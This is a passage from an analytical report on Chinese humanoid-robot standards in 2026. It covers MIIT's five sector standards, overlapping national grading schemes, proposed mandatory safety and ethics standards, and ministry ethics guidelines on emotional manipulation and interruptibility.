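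More than 200 people attended, including representatives of Unitree, Xiaomi Robotics, ZTE and Galbot, which all have a connection to MIIT/TC8. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips, and Deep Robotics, best known for four-legged machines, also sent representatives. The University of Bamberg in Germany was the one foreign university. Its presence is more foreign participation than the ministry's committee has shown among its members, although attending a launch is not the same as drafting.

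On the same day, Hubei province's electronics standards committee set up a working group on humanoids and embodied intelligence, with 29 member organizations. Hubei had been preparing its own robot ID numbers in May, so the province seems determined to play a part in the field. The group could write local standards, though these would be of little use to manufacturers if other provinces wrote different ones.

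The test methods will almost certainly be finished after the requirements. If the seven projects take the usual 18 months, the texts will be ready in early 2028, nearly a year after GB/T 48317 takes effect. Until then, companies can use the simulation standard, any tests in GB/T 48317 and CAICT's benchmark. A buyer who sees a declaration of conformity in 2027 would be wise to ask how the maker measured the figures.

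### Five sector standards from the ministry's committee

MIIT published MIIT/TC8's first batch of five sector standards on 16 November, in Announcement No. 30 of 2026, and they took effect the same day. The lack of a transition period matters little because the standards are voluntary, and makers don't have to declare conformity before they are ready. 中金在线 gives the titles and describes the contents.

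| Number | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353-2026 | Training grounds | Planning, building and running sites where robots practise and record data |
| SJ/T 12354-2026 | Training data | Managing data from collection to destruction |
| SJ/T 12355-2026 | Grading of intelligence | Six levels, L0 to L5 |
| SJ/T 12356-2026 | Integrated electric joints | Interfaces, performance and tests for joints in the torso, legs and elsewhere |
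| SJ/T 12357-2026 | Dexterous hands | Design, testing, evaluation and delivery |

The report of the announcement does not name any drafters, though the forewords of the standards should.

The standard on joints is likely to matter most to suppliers. An integrated joint combines a motor, gears, sensors and control electronics in one housing, and a humanoid needs dozens of them. Common interfaces and tests could ease the shortage of suppliers that Zhao Tongyang of EngineAI described at HEIS.

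The standard on hands comes close to the wrist connector example used throughout this report. It is meant to reduce problems with mismatched interfaces when a maker fits a hand to a robot. It is unclear from the published summary whether the standard fixes one bolt pattern and plug, allows several, or only requires makers to document their own. A single required design would save a hand maker a great deal, while a documentation requirement would save very little.

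Its title is also the only one of the five that mentions embodied intelligence. This makes sense because the same hand could go on a humanoid, a wheeled robot or a fixed arm. The other four cover only humanoids, even though four-legged robots also have joints and need training data.

A national standard may soon replace MIIT's standard on dexterous hands. Securities Times reported in September, under the headline *灵巧手相关国标预计年底对外公示*, that national standards for these hands would probably be made public by the end of the year. Once a recommended national standard on the same subject takes effect, MIIT has to withdraw its own. Makers who had followed MIIT's standard might then have to change their products if the national one specified different interfaces.

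A second scale for grading robots may also be coming. SESEC had listed SC42's grading project as "canceled" in the spring, but Gasgoo reported in October that a national guidance document called *Artificial Intelligence – Intelligence Classification for Embodied Intelligence* had reached the approval stage. SC42 may have restarted the work under a new number, or the cancellation may have been a formality. Either way, the ministry's committee does not seem to have taken over the whole subject.

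If SAC publishes that document, its national scale for all kinds of embodied intelligence might weight abilities differently. The same humanoid could then be rated L3 on one scale and L2 on the other, and its maker would advertise the higher rating.

Daimon is also involved in that document and in two draft national standards that were open for comment in October. One sets general requirements for the remote control of robots. The other covers datasets for whole-body operation and is the second part of a series on humanoid data. That series, SC42's guidance on data quality and MIIT/TC8's standard on data management make at least three sets of Chinese rules on recordings of robots.

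MIIT/TC8 plans to promote the five standards, assess how well they work, and connect them with testing and certification. If the committee keeps to its calendar, the second HEIS meeting will take place around the end of February 2027, about a month before the six national standards take effect.

### Nine proposals for mandatory standards

All of these standards are voluntary. On 2 December MIIT took a first formal step towards binding ones with its notice *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). The notice invited comments from 3 to 9 December on nine proposed projects for mandatory national standards. Xinhua names three of them, which cover the electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design of humanoid robots. The other six may not concern humanoids.

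The three subjects fit the preliminary research on mandatory standards that Yin had described in the summer, so MIIT/TC8 probably prepared at least some of the proposals. Xinhua does not mention the committee.

Xinhua describes only the ethics project in detail. The standard would apply to everyone from developers to recyclers, and the reported requirements fall into two groups. Those on data include:

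- informed consent, and automatic protection in private settings
- encrypted storage of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints
- deletion of data after a set time, and irreversible destruction when the robot is scrapped

Those on behaviour include:

- a continuous reminder, while the robot is on, that it is a robot
- the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- a single control that switches off any emotional mode
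- a ban on leading users into emotional dependence, and limits on "excessive" emotional companionship

The robot would also carry a unique code that nobody can alter, in line with the ministry's draft rule on identity codes. The voluntary group standard of May already requires data to be destroyed at the end of a robot's life, and that requirement would become legally binding.

Some of these requirements would be easy to test. For example, an inspector can press the switch and see whether the emotional mode stops. Excessive companionship would be harder to test, because a laboratory can't tell by examining the robot whether someone who talks to it for three hours a day is dependent on it or simply enjoys the conversation. The drafters may have to settle for a measurable requirement, such as a reminder after a certain time.

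It's reasonable for a robot to ask before it hugs someone, but asking is harder to require in care work. A care robot may lift a patient out of bed perhaps ten times a day, and a patient with dementia may not be able to confirm that they agree. The standard would need to either let a relative or nurse consent for the patient or clearly distinguish care from intimacy.

The law also limits mandatory standards to a short list of purposes. Privacy and emotional dependence fit that list less obviously than physical safety does, though MIIT could argue that they concern health or the basic needs of social management.

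Two days earlier, on 30 November, the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. Under the guidelines, Xinhua reports, these robots should carry obvious markers, must not pass themselves off as human, and should allow people to interrupt or stop them. Developers should prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation, especially in robots for children, old people and people with disabilities. The guidelines set out principles for developers, while a mandatory standard would need requirements that a product can pass or fail. The guidelines agree with MIIT's proposal on emotional manipulation, which suggests that this part of the proposal has support beyond one ministry.

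SAC still has to approve the projects. If it did so in early 2027, the finished texts would be due by early 2029 under the 24-month limit. Millions of people may have encountered a humanoid robot by then, and until then the industry will have to rely mostly on the voluntary standards.

### Encryption and military use

Cheung predicted in December 2025 that Chinese humanoids would have to use Chinese cryptography, and that military needs would shape their standards. The summaries of the eleven standards published since then contain no requirement of either kind. The national standards deal with walking, grasping, perception and planning at levels suited to warehouse work. The sector standards on training data and training grounds cover data security and protected networks. Their clauses could refer to cryptographic standards that the press summaries leave out, so the full texts would be a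 better test.

The proposed rule on encrypted storage of biometric data comes closest to Cheung's prediction. Encryption is an ordinary way to protect such data, and Xinhua doesn't report that the standard would prescribe a particular method. If the drafters required a Chinese algorithm such as SM4, foreign makers would have to build it into the robots they sell in China, and Cheung would be right about that part. The requirement still wouldn't give the authorities access to the robots, because access depends on who holds the keys.

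There is no comparable evidence of military influence. Two universities with close ties to defence research, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, were at the launch of the test methods in Wuhan. But both are also leading engineering schools, and the visitors from Bamberg attended the same launch.
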